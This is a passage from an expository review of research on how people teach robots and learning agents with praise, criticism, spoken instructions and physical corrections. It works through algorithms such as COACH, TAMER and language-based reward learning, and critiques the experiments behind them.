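- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking it. The trainer gradually reduced praise, matched its size to how much the robot improved, and taught the last two behaviours by building on simpler ones. To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, for example, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and finally pressed +4.

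That single press could work because of the traces. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action from one second earlier counted about a fifth as much as the latest one. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action from a minute earlier counted more than 80% as much. The +4 button therefore reinforced the entire route to the cylinder, including any mistakes along the way.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the two composite ones. Lure training failed because TAMER had no long trace to reinforce a whole route. It also tended to forget earlier training. After the trainer taught it what to do near the cylinder, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course.

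The researchers then set up a situation in which TAMER forgot every time. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forwards if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first used many rapid rewards, which added up to a strong signal, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to move forwards. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one ordinary reward for this, it moved forwards.

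A made-up example shows how praise can have this effect. Suppose that, with both objects in view, TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3.5 for moving forwards. The trainer rewards staying with +1. TAMER then moves its prediction for staying towards 1. With a step size of 0.25, the prediction falls from 4 to 3.25, which is lower than the prediction for moving forwards.

TAMER ignores complete silence, so a teacher who suddenly stops praising a skill does less damage than one who fades the praise gradually. Fading praise doesn't do this damage in COACH, because any positive signal makes the action more likely. The TurtleBot case doesn't show how often TAMER would unlearn a skill with ordinary teachers, since the researchers designed the example to make it happen. It also doesn't show that ordinary people could train COACH in two minutes, because the trainer understood the algorithm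 and deliberately used the strategies it was built for.

### When praise makes a habit hard to correct

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, point out that COACH's update shrinks when the policy gives one action a probability close to 1. They predict that a teacher would then struggle to correct the policy, but they did not test this.

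The three-action example shows how strong the effect could be. When all the actions are equally likely, one criticism lowers the probability of the chosen action by about six percentage points. If earlier praise has raised that probability to 95%, one criticism lowers it by only about 0.1 points. With a learning rate of 0.3, it takes more than 40 criticisms to lower the probability from 95% to 50%.

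This is a problem for policy shaping, the strategy that COACH is meant to support. If a teacher praises a detour until the robot almost always takes it, her first criticisms of the detour will have very little effect. The TurtleBot used a variant of the update that responds faster because it changes the preferences directly, so we can't tell from its two-minute lessons how serious the problem is for the basic version.

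Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) later found a similar problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, when they trained agents in the video game Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. The original COACH, working from features of the screen image, sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. The researchers suspected that the policy was too simple for such complex images.

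Deep COACH, a version of COACH that uses a neural network, adds a term to the update that keeps the action probabilities close to equal, so that a few feedback signals can change which action is most likely. It learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. It sometimes forgot part of the patrol but usually recovered, whereas a neural-network version of TAMER sometimes forgot permanently.

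Deep COACH also stores stretches of past behaviour, together with the feedback they received, and learns from them again later. It adjusts for changes in how likely the policy is to choose those actions, but it does not adjust the feedback. That is a problem if teachers judge actions relative to the learner's earlier behaviour. If someone praises a detour on the third try and criticises it on the fortieth, the algorithm keeps learning from the old praise.

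Two of the researchers did all the training, and they gave less feedback as the agents improved. Early on, most of their feedback was criticism, unlike that of Sophie's players. Arumugam and colleagues treat the decline as a sign of policy-dependent feedback, but a fixed habit of commenting mainly on mistakes would produce the same decline. The researchers left tests with untrained teachers for future work.

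### Later evidence from untrained teachers

Larger studies with recruited teachers have used algorithms other than COACH. In *CREW* (2024), for instance, 50 people each spent 30 minutes guiding agents through three games, but the agents learned with a version of TAMER. Such studies can still show whether people's standards change, but not how well COACH would adapt to those changes.

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) checked whether 50 people changed their standards while scoring agents that were learning to bowl, search for treasure and play hide-and-seek. They found pairs of nearly identical clips that received very different scores at different moments in a session. They think people first reward an agent for exploring and later expect it to head for the goal.

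Careless scoring would produce the same kind of mismatch, and Ji and Chen do not show that scores for the same behaviour fell as the agent improved. But their algorithm provides some indirect support for a shifting standard. It compares scores only if a person gave them within the same five seconds, which leaves little time for the standard to change. For the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained this way outperformed agents that learned from the raw scores, but did worse when the researchers removed the five-second limit. With all 50 people, the method was slightly worse than using raw scores in the treasure game, until the researchers combined the outputs of models trained on different people.

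Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, looked more closely at what people compare a learner with. They asked 243 online participants to each help a learner find one target among 64 objects, which differed in six features, such as shape, colour and pattern. Participants could only rate each of the learner's choices on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2).

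Every learner followed the same script for three turns. It got no features right, then the shape, then the shape and the colour. On the fourth turn, it again matched the target on two features, but which two depended on the group:

| What the learner got right on the fourth turn | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The shape, as before, and the pattern | −0.27 |
| The colour, as before, and the pattern | −0.93 |
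| The pattern and the tone, but no longer the shape or the colour | −1.32 |

This experiment reversed the design of the dog experiment by keeping the history the same and varying the final action. All three choices were equally close to the target and earned the same number of points, but people were harshest towards the learner that had abandoned both of the features it had already got right, even though it had found two new ones. A teacher with a fixed standard based on closeness or points should have rated all three equally, as should a teacher who considered only whether the learner had done better or worse than last time.

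Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers want to establish common ground with the learner before moving on to something new. The order of the features may have contributed, because shape always came first and colour second. People may also care more about shape. If Sarin and Cushman are right, a single number such as the advantage leaves out part of what teachers respond to, because they also keep track of which lessons the learner has retained. On a five-point scale, teachers can express disappointment but can't tell the learner which feature it should have kept.

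## Teaching in words: from explanation to praise

A teacher who can speak can tell the learner which feature to keep, before or after it makes a mistake. Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues at Yale University studied this kind of teaching in *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2009). People talked one at a time, without a script, to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down.

People changed what they said and how they said it depending on how well the dinosaur had done so far. They commented before it had finished an action, and they used intensely emotional tones of voice without prompting. Kim and colleagues sort the speech into three phases: direction before the dinosaur acts, guidance as it shows what it is about to do, and feedback after it has acted. A teacher might say "get the red one", then "no, not that one!" as the dinosaur turns to a blue tower, and "good boy" when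 the red one falls.

If an algorithm treats all of this as reward, the shout in the middle lowers the value of whatever the dinosaur did last. Sophie's players caused the same confusion when they rewarded her for her next move. Kim and colleagues also conclude that people's speech contradicts the usual assumption that reward is stable. Their findings describe teachers and don't show whether a robot learns better or worse from such feedback.

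Later work looked more closely at tone of voice. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) allowed 14 teachers to say only "yes" and "no", and asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old. The agent had to carry a nut to a squirrel without hitting a bomb. A second participant, who could hear the teacher but didn't know the task, secretly steered the agent. The researchers did this because teachers in early trials had toned down their voices when the agent followed a fixed path and ignored them.

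As with Sophie, positive feedback was more common than negative. Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". But loudness rose and fell with the quality of the agent's moves for only three of them. Knierim and colleagues measured quality against perfect play, so even a close match would have suggested that teachers used a fixed standard, not one that changed as the agent learned.

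How much people talk depends partly on the experiment. In *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022) analysed the speech of 18 people who showed a robot how to open a box and cut up a wooden banana. Those who knew only that the robot could hear them talked for 58% of the time while doing the task themselves, but for 28% while moving the robot's arm through it. Among those asked to narrate, the figures were 90% and 72%. Both groups talked less while moving the arm, so a teacher who goes quiet may just be busy with the demonstration.

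### Ten rounds of coloured shapes

To see how the content of teaching changes, we need a record of the same teacher and learner over several rounds. Sumers, Ho and colleagues collected such records from 104 pairs of online workers in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021). In each pair, the learner steered a robot around a field and picked up coloured shapes, while the teacher watched and then sent chat messages.

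Each round had 20 objects, five in each corner, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach only one corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points, and only the teacher could see its value. Its colour indicated whether it was good or bad, and its shape how good or how bad. The researchers shuffled the colours and shapes between pairs, so a pink square could add points for one pair and subtract them for another. The layout changed every round, but within a pair the colours and shapes kept their meanings.

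Sumers and colleagues distinguish three forms of feedback:

| Form | Example from the game | What the message is about | Rounds that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | The objects the learner has just collected | 63% |
| Descriptive | "The light-blue squares are high valued" | A kind of object | 34% |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | An action the learner should have taken | 6% |

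The shares add up to more than 100% because teachers could use several forms in one round. They are approximate because a program sorted the messages. It was trained on 685 hand-labelled messages and scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. Descriptive and imperative messages are both instruction, but descriptions stay useful for longer. An imperative such as "top left" doesn't help in the next round, when different objects lie there. Sumers and colleagues add that imperatives were rare partly because spelling out the best set of objects takes more effort than saying which kinds are good.

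Teachers started with descriptions and moved towards evaluation as their learners' scores improved. On the sixth level, learners did badly, and the trend reversed.

The return of descriptions in the sixth round helps to rule out explanations based on time alone. A tired teacher might drift towards "Good job" because it is quicker to type than an explanation. Descriptions also become less useful as the game goes on, because a message sent after the second round can help in eight more rounds and a message sent after the ninth in only one. Both effects grow steadily, so neither would bring descriptions back. The values available on each level were the same for every pair, so performance probably dropped because the level itself was hard, which had little to do with how long the teacher had been working.

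Teachers who always praised good rounds and explained after bad ones would produce the same pattern, so the reversal can't show that teachers changed their rule. To find out whether they did, we would have to compare what teachers wrote after equally bad rounds early and late in the game. The sixth level may also have made the learner choose between kinds of object that the teacher hadn't yet explained. Sumers and colleagues present the shift and its reversal as a visible trend, without a statistical test.

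Even if the rule never changed, the learner got roughly the help Wood recommends to tutors, more specific after failure and less specific after success. The game is therefore good evidence that teachers' language follows performance, though its learners were people, who could read the messages and work out what they meant, and a program would need a procedure for doing that. Other experiments have directly studied another choice people make when responding to an error, whether to correct it or only judge it.

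### From a sentence to an estimate

The learner's problem is to work out what each kind of object is worth. With three colours and three shapes, that means nine unknown numbers. The simplest of the learning programs in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, which the researchers call the "literal" learner, deals with each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks and decides whether each part is evaluative, imperative or descriptive.
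2. It scores the sentiment of each part, meaning how positive or negative the words are, with a ready-made program designed for social media posts. The result, ζ, runs from −30 to 30.
3. It lists the features, f, that the words refer to. For praise or criticism, these are the objects the learner has just collected. For an imperative, they are the objects in the corner the teacher named, and for a description, the kind of object she mentioned. It scales the list so that the entries add up to 1.
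4. It adjusts its estimates so that they come closer to explaining the sentiment.

The last step is Bayesian linear regression. It assumes that

ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f₉w₉ + noise

where w₁ to w₉ are the values the learner wants to know. Before the first message, the learner's estimate for every kind of object is 0 with a variance of 25, so it is about 95% sure that the value lies between −10 and 10. The noise has a variance of 0.5. When a message mentions only one kind of object, and it is the first message about that kind, the new estimate is

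(0 ÷ 25 + ζ ÷ 0.5) ÷ (1 ÷ 25 + 1 ÷ 0.5)

The program gave "The light-blue squares are high valued" a sentiment of 13. This raises the estimate for blue squares from 0 to 26 ÷ 2.04, or 12.7, and lowers its standard deviation from 5 to 0.7. The estimate is too high, since no object is worth more than 10. But the learner only has to choose between corners, so the error does little harm as long as the learner overrates the other good objects in the same way.

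Suppose instead that the learner has collected one blue square worth 9 points and one yellow triangle worth −2. The round was a success overall, and the teacher writes "good job". To keep the comparison fair, the sentiment is again 13. Each kind of object makes up half of f. The regression can estimate only their average, about 13, so it raises both estimates to 12.5, each with a standard deviation of 3.6. In the next round, the learner will pursue yellow triangles as readily as blue squares. After the description, it would have pursued the squares and learned nothing about the triangles.

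Praise can still resolve this if the learner's behaviour varies. Suppose the learner collects only a yellow triangle in the next round, and the teacher's criticism has a sentiment of −10. The estimate for triangles then falls to about −9, and the estimate for squares rises to 33 because the regression now attributes all of the earlier praise to the squares. The value of 33 is unrealistic, but the estimates correctly rank squares above triangles.

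"Good job" gives the learner less information than a description does. It spreads the credit over everything the learner did, and it can't cover anything the learner hasn't done. For example, a teacher can describe a kind of object that the learner has never touched, but she can't praise the learner for collecting one. These limits don't matter much late in the game, because a learner who already knows the code only needs to hear that nothing has changed.

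### When the learner is a program

Sumers and colleagues then ran the game again with programs as learners and 148 new people as teachers. Besides the literal learner, they built a "pragmatic" one, which also interprets what people leave out. If a teacher writes just "pink circles", with no sign of approval or disapproval, the pragmatic learner takes this to mean that pink circles are good. After every message, it also lowers its estimates for every feature the message didn't mention, on the assumption that people mention what matters.

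The third learner was a small neural network with no rules about forms of feedback. It was trained on 388 rounds of the first experiment to predict the nine values from the teacher's words and the objects collected. The researchers created more training rounds by swapping colours with each other and shapes with each other, along with the words for them, in all 36 possible ways.

The scores in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels. The researchers also tested each program by replaying messages that teachers had written for somebody else in the first experiment.

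| Learner | Live teachers | Score with live teachers | Points behind human learners | Score with replayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 46 | 34.7 | 9.6 | 30.6 |
| Pragmatic | 47 | 42.8 | 1.5 | 38.2 |
| Neural network | 55 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 |
| Human | 104 | 44.3 | – | – |

The pragmatic learner performed almost as well as human learners, even though the programs learned only from the messages and the humans also saw their score after every round. Across live and replayed sessions combined, it scored an estimated 7.8 points higher than the literal learner (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and 11.5 points higher than the network (3.7 to 19.4). The difference between the literal learner and the network could be due to chance.

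The replays make it possible to compare teachers who could see the learner's mistakes with teachers who were responding to another learner's. All three programs scored higher on average with live teachers, but Sumers and colleagues found no significant overall effect of live teaching. Its advantage did grow significantly over the ten rounds, which they attribute to teachers fitting their messages to what the learner had just done.

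This is some evidence that responsive teaching helps a program learn, and most studies of robot teachers offer less. But it doesn't show that scaffolding in particular helps. A live teacher can point out the object this learner keeps getting wrong, which would help even if she never moved from description to praise. The live and replayed teachers also came from two different recruitment sites, and the live ones were addressing a program.

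In a further test, the researchers let each program learn from only one form of message at a time. They drew the messages at random from the whole first experiment, together with the rounds the messages referred to. They then measured each program's score on 100 new levels.

| Learner | Descriptive only | Evaluative only | Imperative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.6 | 38.7 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 58.2 | 50.4 | 31.7 |

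Descriptions worked best, but the literal learner scored only two points higher with them than with evaluation. This gap is smaller than the worked example would suggest, possibly because of how the test drew its messages. Teachers mostly used evaluation once their learners were doing well, so the programs often received "good job" along with a list of the objects a skilled person had picked up, which is close to a demonstration. A robot that starts from nothing would receive praise and criticism about its own clumsy rounds, and would probably learn less from them.

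The pragmatic learner gained more from descriptions, by eight points. When a teacher says that blue squares are valuable, this learner also lowers its estimate of the value of everything else, and in this game that guess was usually good enough.

### The order of explanation and praise

These findings don't establish that explaining first and praising later is the best order. Sumers and colleagues let teachers choose their own order, and their test of single forms of feedback used random draws. They did not compare teachers who explained first with those who praised first or kept the same mixture throughout.

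In Bayesian linear regression, each message adds a fixed amount of evidence, so the same messages about the same rounds produce the same final estimates in any order. The pragmatic learner and the network update in this way too. For these programs, order can matter only through what the learner does during teaching. An early description can improve more rounds than a late one, and praise carries more information when the learner has done something worth copying.

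This suggests that teachers' usual order is a good one, but to test it, researchers would need to assign the order. Half the teachers could send only descriptions for five rounds and then only judgements for five, and the other half could do the reverse. The total score would show which order is better during training, and extra rounds without messages would show which order teaches the learner more. The result might differ from what the regression predicts if the learners are human, or are programs that trust early messages more than late ones.

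One experiment tested how people choose a form of teaching as the learner's independence changes, though it did not vary the learner's skill. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. For each tourist, the guide could either name one mushroom to pick or describe a feature, such as that spotted mushrooms are worth +1. Guides could see the patch the tourist was about to visit and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone.

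An invented example shows why this should matter. Suppose naming the best mushroom earns the tourist 2 points in the first patch but only 0.2 in each later one, because that mushroom may not grow there. A description earns 1.5 points in the first patch and 1 in each later one. It earns less than naming in the first patch because it leaves some doubt about which mushroom to pick. Naming therefore earns more over a single patch (2 points to 1.5), but describing earns more over four (4.5 to 2.6).

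The guides behaved much as this reasoning predicts. They preferred to name a mushroom when the tourist had only one patch to visit, and to give descriptions when there were several. Of the 99 guides, 96 used both forms. They never found out how their tourists had done, so we can't learn from the mushroom study how people react to a learner's progress. It does suggest why descriptions came first in the game of coloured shapes, where learners had up to nine more rounds to play on new layouts.

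It also complicates the idea that instruction should fade as a learner becomes independent. A learner who is about to work alone benefits most from a general description, as long as it still has something to learn. In the coloured-shapes game, the code was small enough for a teacher to explain in a few messages. After that, she had nothing left to describe and could only give praise.

### Robots taught in free speech

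The literal learner worked because its designers had listed the likely words for each colour and shape in advance. Large language models make most of that work unnecessary because they can connect a sentence to a robot's situation without such a list. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used them to teach a simulated self-driving car through both speech and steering.

Suppose a driver pulls the car away from a traffic cone. The same movement takes it out of the middle of its lane, so from the steering alone the car might learn that the driver dislikes the middle. If the driver also says "stay away from the cones", one language model picks out distance from cones as the relevant feature. A second then estimates how far its weight should shift and how clearly the words say so. For each feature, the weight changes by

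[σ² ÷ (Λσ² + 1)] × ΔΦ + [1 ÷ (Λσ² + 1)] × μ

Here ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the steering, μ is the shift implied by the words, and σ² is the uncertainty about the words. Λ measures how strongly the car keeps its old weight, and it is high for features the driver wasn't talking about. With Λ at 1 and clear words (σ² = 0.1), the update is 0.09 × ΔΦ + 0.91 × μ, so it depends mostly on the words. With a vague "be careful" (σ² = 10), the two multipliers are swapped and the steering has the larger effect.

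In simulations, and with 12 expert users who taught a robot arm, words alone did about as well as the combination, although the language model still had information about the physical correction. With 15 non-experts at a steering wheel, the combination learned the target preferences significantly better than either words or steering alone. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that the non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the car's features. In the coloured-shapes game, this would count as an imperative. Imperatives were rare there, where they took effort and soon went out of date, but they come naturally to someone watching a car drift towards a cone. The mix of forms therefore depends on the task as well as the learner, and a robot that understands only descriptions would miss much of what people say.

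QuickLAP also interprets messages differently from the coloured-shapes regression, which takes "good job" as a measure of how much the collected objects are worth, whoever collected them. QuickLAP assumes that the driver compares the car's current behaviour with what they want, and chooses words that would close the gap. Under this assumption, a driver whose preference stays the same gives large corrections at first and smaller ones as the car improves, so shrinking feedback doesn't suggest that the driver has changed their mind. Abi Nader and colleagues tested how well the car learned, but not whether drivers' words became milder as the gap closed.

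Other recent systems try to reuse corrections in later tasks. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMO, which stores remarks such as "no, go higher" from many users in a shared memory. A language model rewrites each remark in more general terms, then groups related entries and turns them into guidance and reusable program code, for instance for opening any kind of door. On new tasks, MEMO succeeded more often than systems that only looked up relevant past remarks. In effect, it turns imperatives into descriptions, which is part of what the teachers in the coloured-shapes game did for their learners.

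If nobody interrupts and the robot completes a step, MEMO also saves the code for that step as an example of success. This suits a teacher who comments only on mistakes. But if a teacher tolerates a clumsy movement because the robot is a beginner, MEMO could save that movement as a success, and the entry will conflict with her feedback when she later objects to the same movement. Christie and colleagues have the language model remove contradictory feedback during grouping, but an entry records the step, the situation and the correction, not how skilled the robot was at the time. The entries therefore don't show whether one teacher raised her standard or two people disagreed.

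A description is also useless if the robot has no way to represent what it refers to. The nine kinds of object in the coloured-shapes game were built in, but a household robot may not account for whether a cup of coffee passes over a laptop. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which lets a person's typed corrections change which features the robot takes into account. In a user study, people corrected a simulated robot arm over a series of tasks, and by the end FLEX had learned the preference they were teaching. The researchers had fixed that preference beforehand to keep conditions the same for everyone, so the study tests how well a robot can follow imprecise language from a teacher whose goal does not change.

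## Robot errors and the switch between judging and instructing

In the coloured-shapes game, teachers went back to explaining when their learners did badly, but the researchers could not directly control how well the learners did. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) fixed the learner's performance in advance in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*. They showed people short videos of a robot arm that made either a particular mistake or none, and asked them to help it do better.

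### Six attempts at a salad

The arm had to pick up a cup holding the right ingredient and empty it into a mixing bowl. In two of the six videos, it correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four, it added dishwasher pods, poured from an empty cup, failed to close its gripper on the cup of tomatoes, or spilled onions outside the bowl. Each video lasted about 20 seconds, and everyone saw all six in an order that varied from person to person.

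For each video, 32 people had to either judge the robot with "good" or "bad" or pick an instruction from a short list: move forward, backward, left or right, open or close the gripper, or "none". Another 30 people typed whatever feedback they liked. Everyone also marked the part of the video their feedback was about.

| What changed when the robot made an error | Fixed options (32 people) | Free typing (30 people) |
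|---|---|---|
| Stretch of video marked | Shorter | Shorter, but the evidence is weak |
| Content of the feedback | More instructions, fewer judgements | Longer messages |
| Time spent teaching | Longer | No difference found |

Since the order of the videos varied, tiredness and practice can't explain these differences. The same people tended to judge the robot when it succeeded and instruct it when it failed. The list of options partly explains this, because after a success "none" was often the only instruction that fitted.

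Even a teacher who follows a fixed rule like this can appear to shift from instructing to praising as a robot improves. The salad study can't show whether teachers also change the rule, because the robot in the videos wasn't learning.

The marked stretches matter for algorithms such as TAMER and COACH, which must estimate which actions feedback refers to. If the arm reaches the tomatoes correctly and then fails to close its gripper, a "bad" applied to the whole video also criticises the reaching. People avoided this by marking a shorter stretch for errors. An algorithm that assumes the same length for praise and criticism will tend to apply criticism to too many actions or praise to too few.

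### Whether worse errors got a different response

Huang and colleagues conclude that an error's severity matters as well as its presence. After each video, participants rated the robot's performance from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor). Worse ratings were associated with shorter stretches, more instruction and more time when participants chose from fixed options, and with slightly longer messages when they typed freely.

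Judging by the p-values, however, these correlations cover all six videos, including the two successes. A correlation of this kind compares responses in pairs. Six videos make 15 pairs, and eight of them match a success with an error. If people treated all errors alike but differently from successes, those eight pairs would still produce a correlation with severity. To show that severity itself made a difference, the analysis would have to leave out the successes.

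People rated the dishwasher pod error worst, at 4.3 on average, yet they used "good" or "bad" more often for this video than for the other errors. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". A person can't teach a robot that dishwasher pods aren't food by combining instructions such as "left" and "open gripper", so this participant pressed "bad". The choice between judging and instructing seems to have depended less on how bad the error was than on whether the available instructions could express the remedy.

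People who typed freely could have explained about the pods, but many only reported what had gone wrong, such as "the robot missed the bowl, spilling onions". Others encouraged the robot after a failure, as when one person wrote "You'll get it next time" about the missed tomatoes. The literal learner from the coloured-shapes game, which measures how positive a message sounds, could treat this as approval of the failed grasp.

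### The latest mistake and the whole record

Studies of people teaching social norms give better evidence on whether a learner's progress matters. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle asked people to teach a simulated robot how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Teachers could instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5% used both. As the robot made fewer inappropriate responses, teachers instructed it less often, according to Huang and colleagues' summary of the study.

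The same fixed rule of instructing after mistakes could explain this decline, but Chi and Malle report that teachers responded to the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action, and the accumulated evidence of its progress. A poster from the same year, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, adds a fourth factor, teachers' growing trust in the robot.

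A changing feedback rule differs from a fixed one in that it takes account of the evidence accumulated about the robot. For example, two robots might make the same mistake on equally difficult tasks, one after nine good answers and the other after nine bad ones. A teacher who considers only the latest action would treat them alike. A teacher who considers the whole record might just tell the first robot that it was wrong, assuming it knows the task's rule, but explain the rule to the second.

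If Chi and Malle are right, a given mistake becomes more or less likely to lead to an instruction as the robot learns. This change is closer to scaffolding than anything in the salad study. But because an improving robot's record gets better with time, the teacher's fatigue or boredom could still explain part of the change.

A teacher has a practical reason to evaluate a robot that has started to do well. Letting it propose an action shows her what it would do without help, so she learns more about what it has already learned than she would by instructing it.

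### What an instruction adds to a judgement

Judging successes and instructing after errors also makes good use of the teacher's effort. Suppose a learner has seven equally likely actions, each with a probability of 14.3%. It updates its preferences as in the earlier three-action example for COACH, with the same learning rate of 0.3, and treats an instruction as praise for the action the teacher names.

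| The learner's action | The teacher's response | New probability of the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Good" | 18.4% |
| Right | Instruction to do the same again | 18.4% |
| Wrong | "Bad" | 14.8% |
| Wrong | Instruction naming the right action | 18.4% |

After a success, "good" helps the robot as much as an instruction does. After an error, an instruction raises the probability of the right action more than seven times as much as "bad" does, because "bad" spreads the probability taken from the wrong action over all six remaining actions. With only two actions, the instruction's advantage would disappear, since ruling out one action identifies the other.

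*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that accepts both instructions and scores. The learner moved around a grid of 50 squares and had to reach a goal without entering squares of forbidden colours. An instruction made the named action more likely, while a score made the action just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the score's size. Both kinds of feedback changed the learner's estimate of each colour's value, so what it learned about one square also applied to others of the same colour.

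The teachers were programs that mixed instructions and scores in different proportions. More instruction tended to keep violations low, and more scoring tended to help the learner reach the goal. A mix of 70% instruction and 30% scoring seemed the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference.

Unlike the salad study, this experiment measures learning, but its teachers didn't scaffold. They chose between the two methods at random, in the same proportions throughout. Hsiung and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might teach the learner better or faster because they choose more systematically.

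Hsiung and colleagues tested scores that depended on the learner's current policy, and these worked badly. Far-sighted learners reached the goal but broke many norms, while short-sighted ones broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. The successful scores judged only the latest action against ideal behaviour. But the two kinds of simulated teacher also differed in how far ahead they looked, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of judging a learner against its own policy. The researchers attribute the poor results to a mismatch between a teacher who considers long-term consequences and a learner that applies each score to its last action.

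A follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let simulated teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of how to move through each one. The robot then learned faster and performed better. The person who wanted to teach the robot about dishwasher pods had lacked a way to give this kind of general instruction.

### Corrections by hand

People can also correct a physical robot by taking hold of its arm. A push is an instruction about where to go, and many algorithms treat the absence of a push as approval. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's past performance affects when people intervene.

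Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could redirect it at any time. Half supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded on 75% of its attempts if left alone. The other half supervised an incompetent one, which would have succeeded on 25%. They all believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a plan the researchers had set in advance.

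The robot also moved in one of three ways, with ten people for each combination of movement and competence. "Predictable" movements took a short, efficient path. "Legible" movements exaggerated the direction of the target so an observer could guess it early. "Illegible" movements started towards the wrong holes.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore wait longer before correcting it. The opposite happened when its movements were legible or predictable:

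| Movement | Share of the path still ahead at the first correction, competent robot | The same, incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | 16% | 4% |
| Predictable | 14% | 5% |

The researchers think people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. This resembles the relative standard in the dog experiment.

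However, the averages include needless corrections, which interrupted movements that would have succeeded. Depending on how one reads the published figures, these made up between a tenth and a quarter of corrections to the competent robot, but no more than about 2% of those to the incompetent one. If people made needless corrections early, that would explain part of the gap. The timing analysis also treats every correction as independent, although many came from the same person. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the statistical evidence look stronger than it is.

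### Who got away with mistakes

Wang and colleagues also conclude that people withhold necessary corrections more often from an incompetent robot. The numbers behind this claim contradict each other:

| Figure as published | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failing movements that people left uncorrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Share of uncorrected movements that were failures | 7.1% | 4.1% |

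The incompetent robot had 48 failing movements and 16 good ones. If people had left 11.3% of its failures uncorrected, the uncorrected movements would include about five failures and at most 16 good movements. Failures would then make up about a quarter of the uncorrected movements, not the published 4.1%.

The figures fit if the labels on the two rows were swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the incompetent robot's failures, which is two movements, and two failures among about 18 uncorrected movements is 11%. They would have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's 16 failures, which is about one movement, and one failure among about 44 uncorrected movements is between 2% and 3%. Both results are close to the published figures.

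If Wang and colleagues did swap the labels, people overlooked a larger share of the competent robot's failures, which reverses the paper's conclusion but matches the researchers' original prediction, based on trust. The researchers recommend that algorithms be more cautious about treating silence as approval when the robot is competent, but silence would be less reliable with the incompetent robot, mainly because that robot fails much more often. The figures for needless corrections (9.8% for the competent robot and 2.0% for the incompetent one) may also be swapped, and the published averages aren't enough to tell.

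Under either reading, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so their attention did not fade over the 64 movements. Because the robot's competence stayed the same throughout, the study can't show how people would respond to a robot that becomes competent. The legibility of the robot's movements did not significantly affect how well people recognised failures.

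### What people say they would do

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which kinds of help people could give. Hilpert and colleagues left the choice open when they showed people videos of the cleaning robot and the medicine-pushing arm at three stages of training. They sorted the written answers into four parts of a teaching decision, which they call TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies:

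| Part | What it covers | Kinds found in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What prompts the teacher to step in | A lasting pattern or a single event; judged against the robot's own behaviour or against the task; wanted or unwanted |
| Objective | What the teacher wants to change | How the robot moves; what it achieves; what it knows |
| Signal | What the teacher does | Praise or criticism; corrective advice; demonstration; information; deliberately doing nothing |
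| Strategy | The overall approach | Guiding the robot; changing the robot; changing the task; leaving it to explore; watching once it has mastered the task |

The three distinctions among triggers combine into eight types. When the woman with the cleaning robot first praised the detour, the trigger was a single wanted event, judged against the robot's past behaviour. When the robot went back to the detour forty tries later, the trigger was a single unwanted event, judged the same way. An algorithm that receives only "good" and "bad" can't distinguish feedback with these triggers from judgements about the task.

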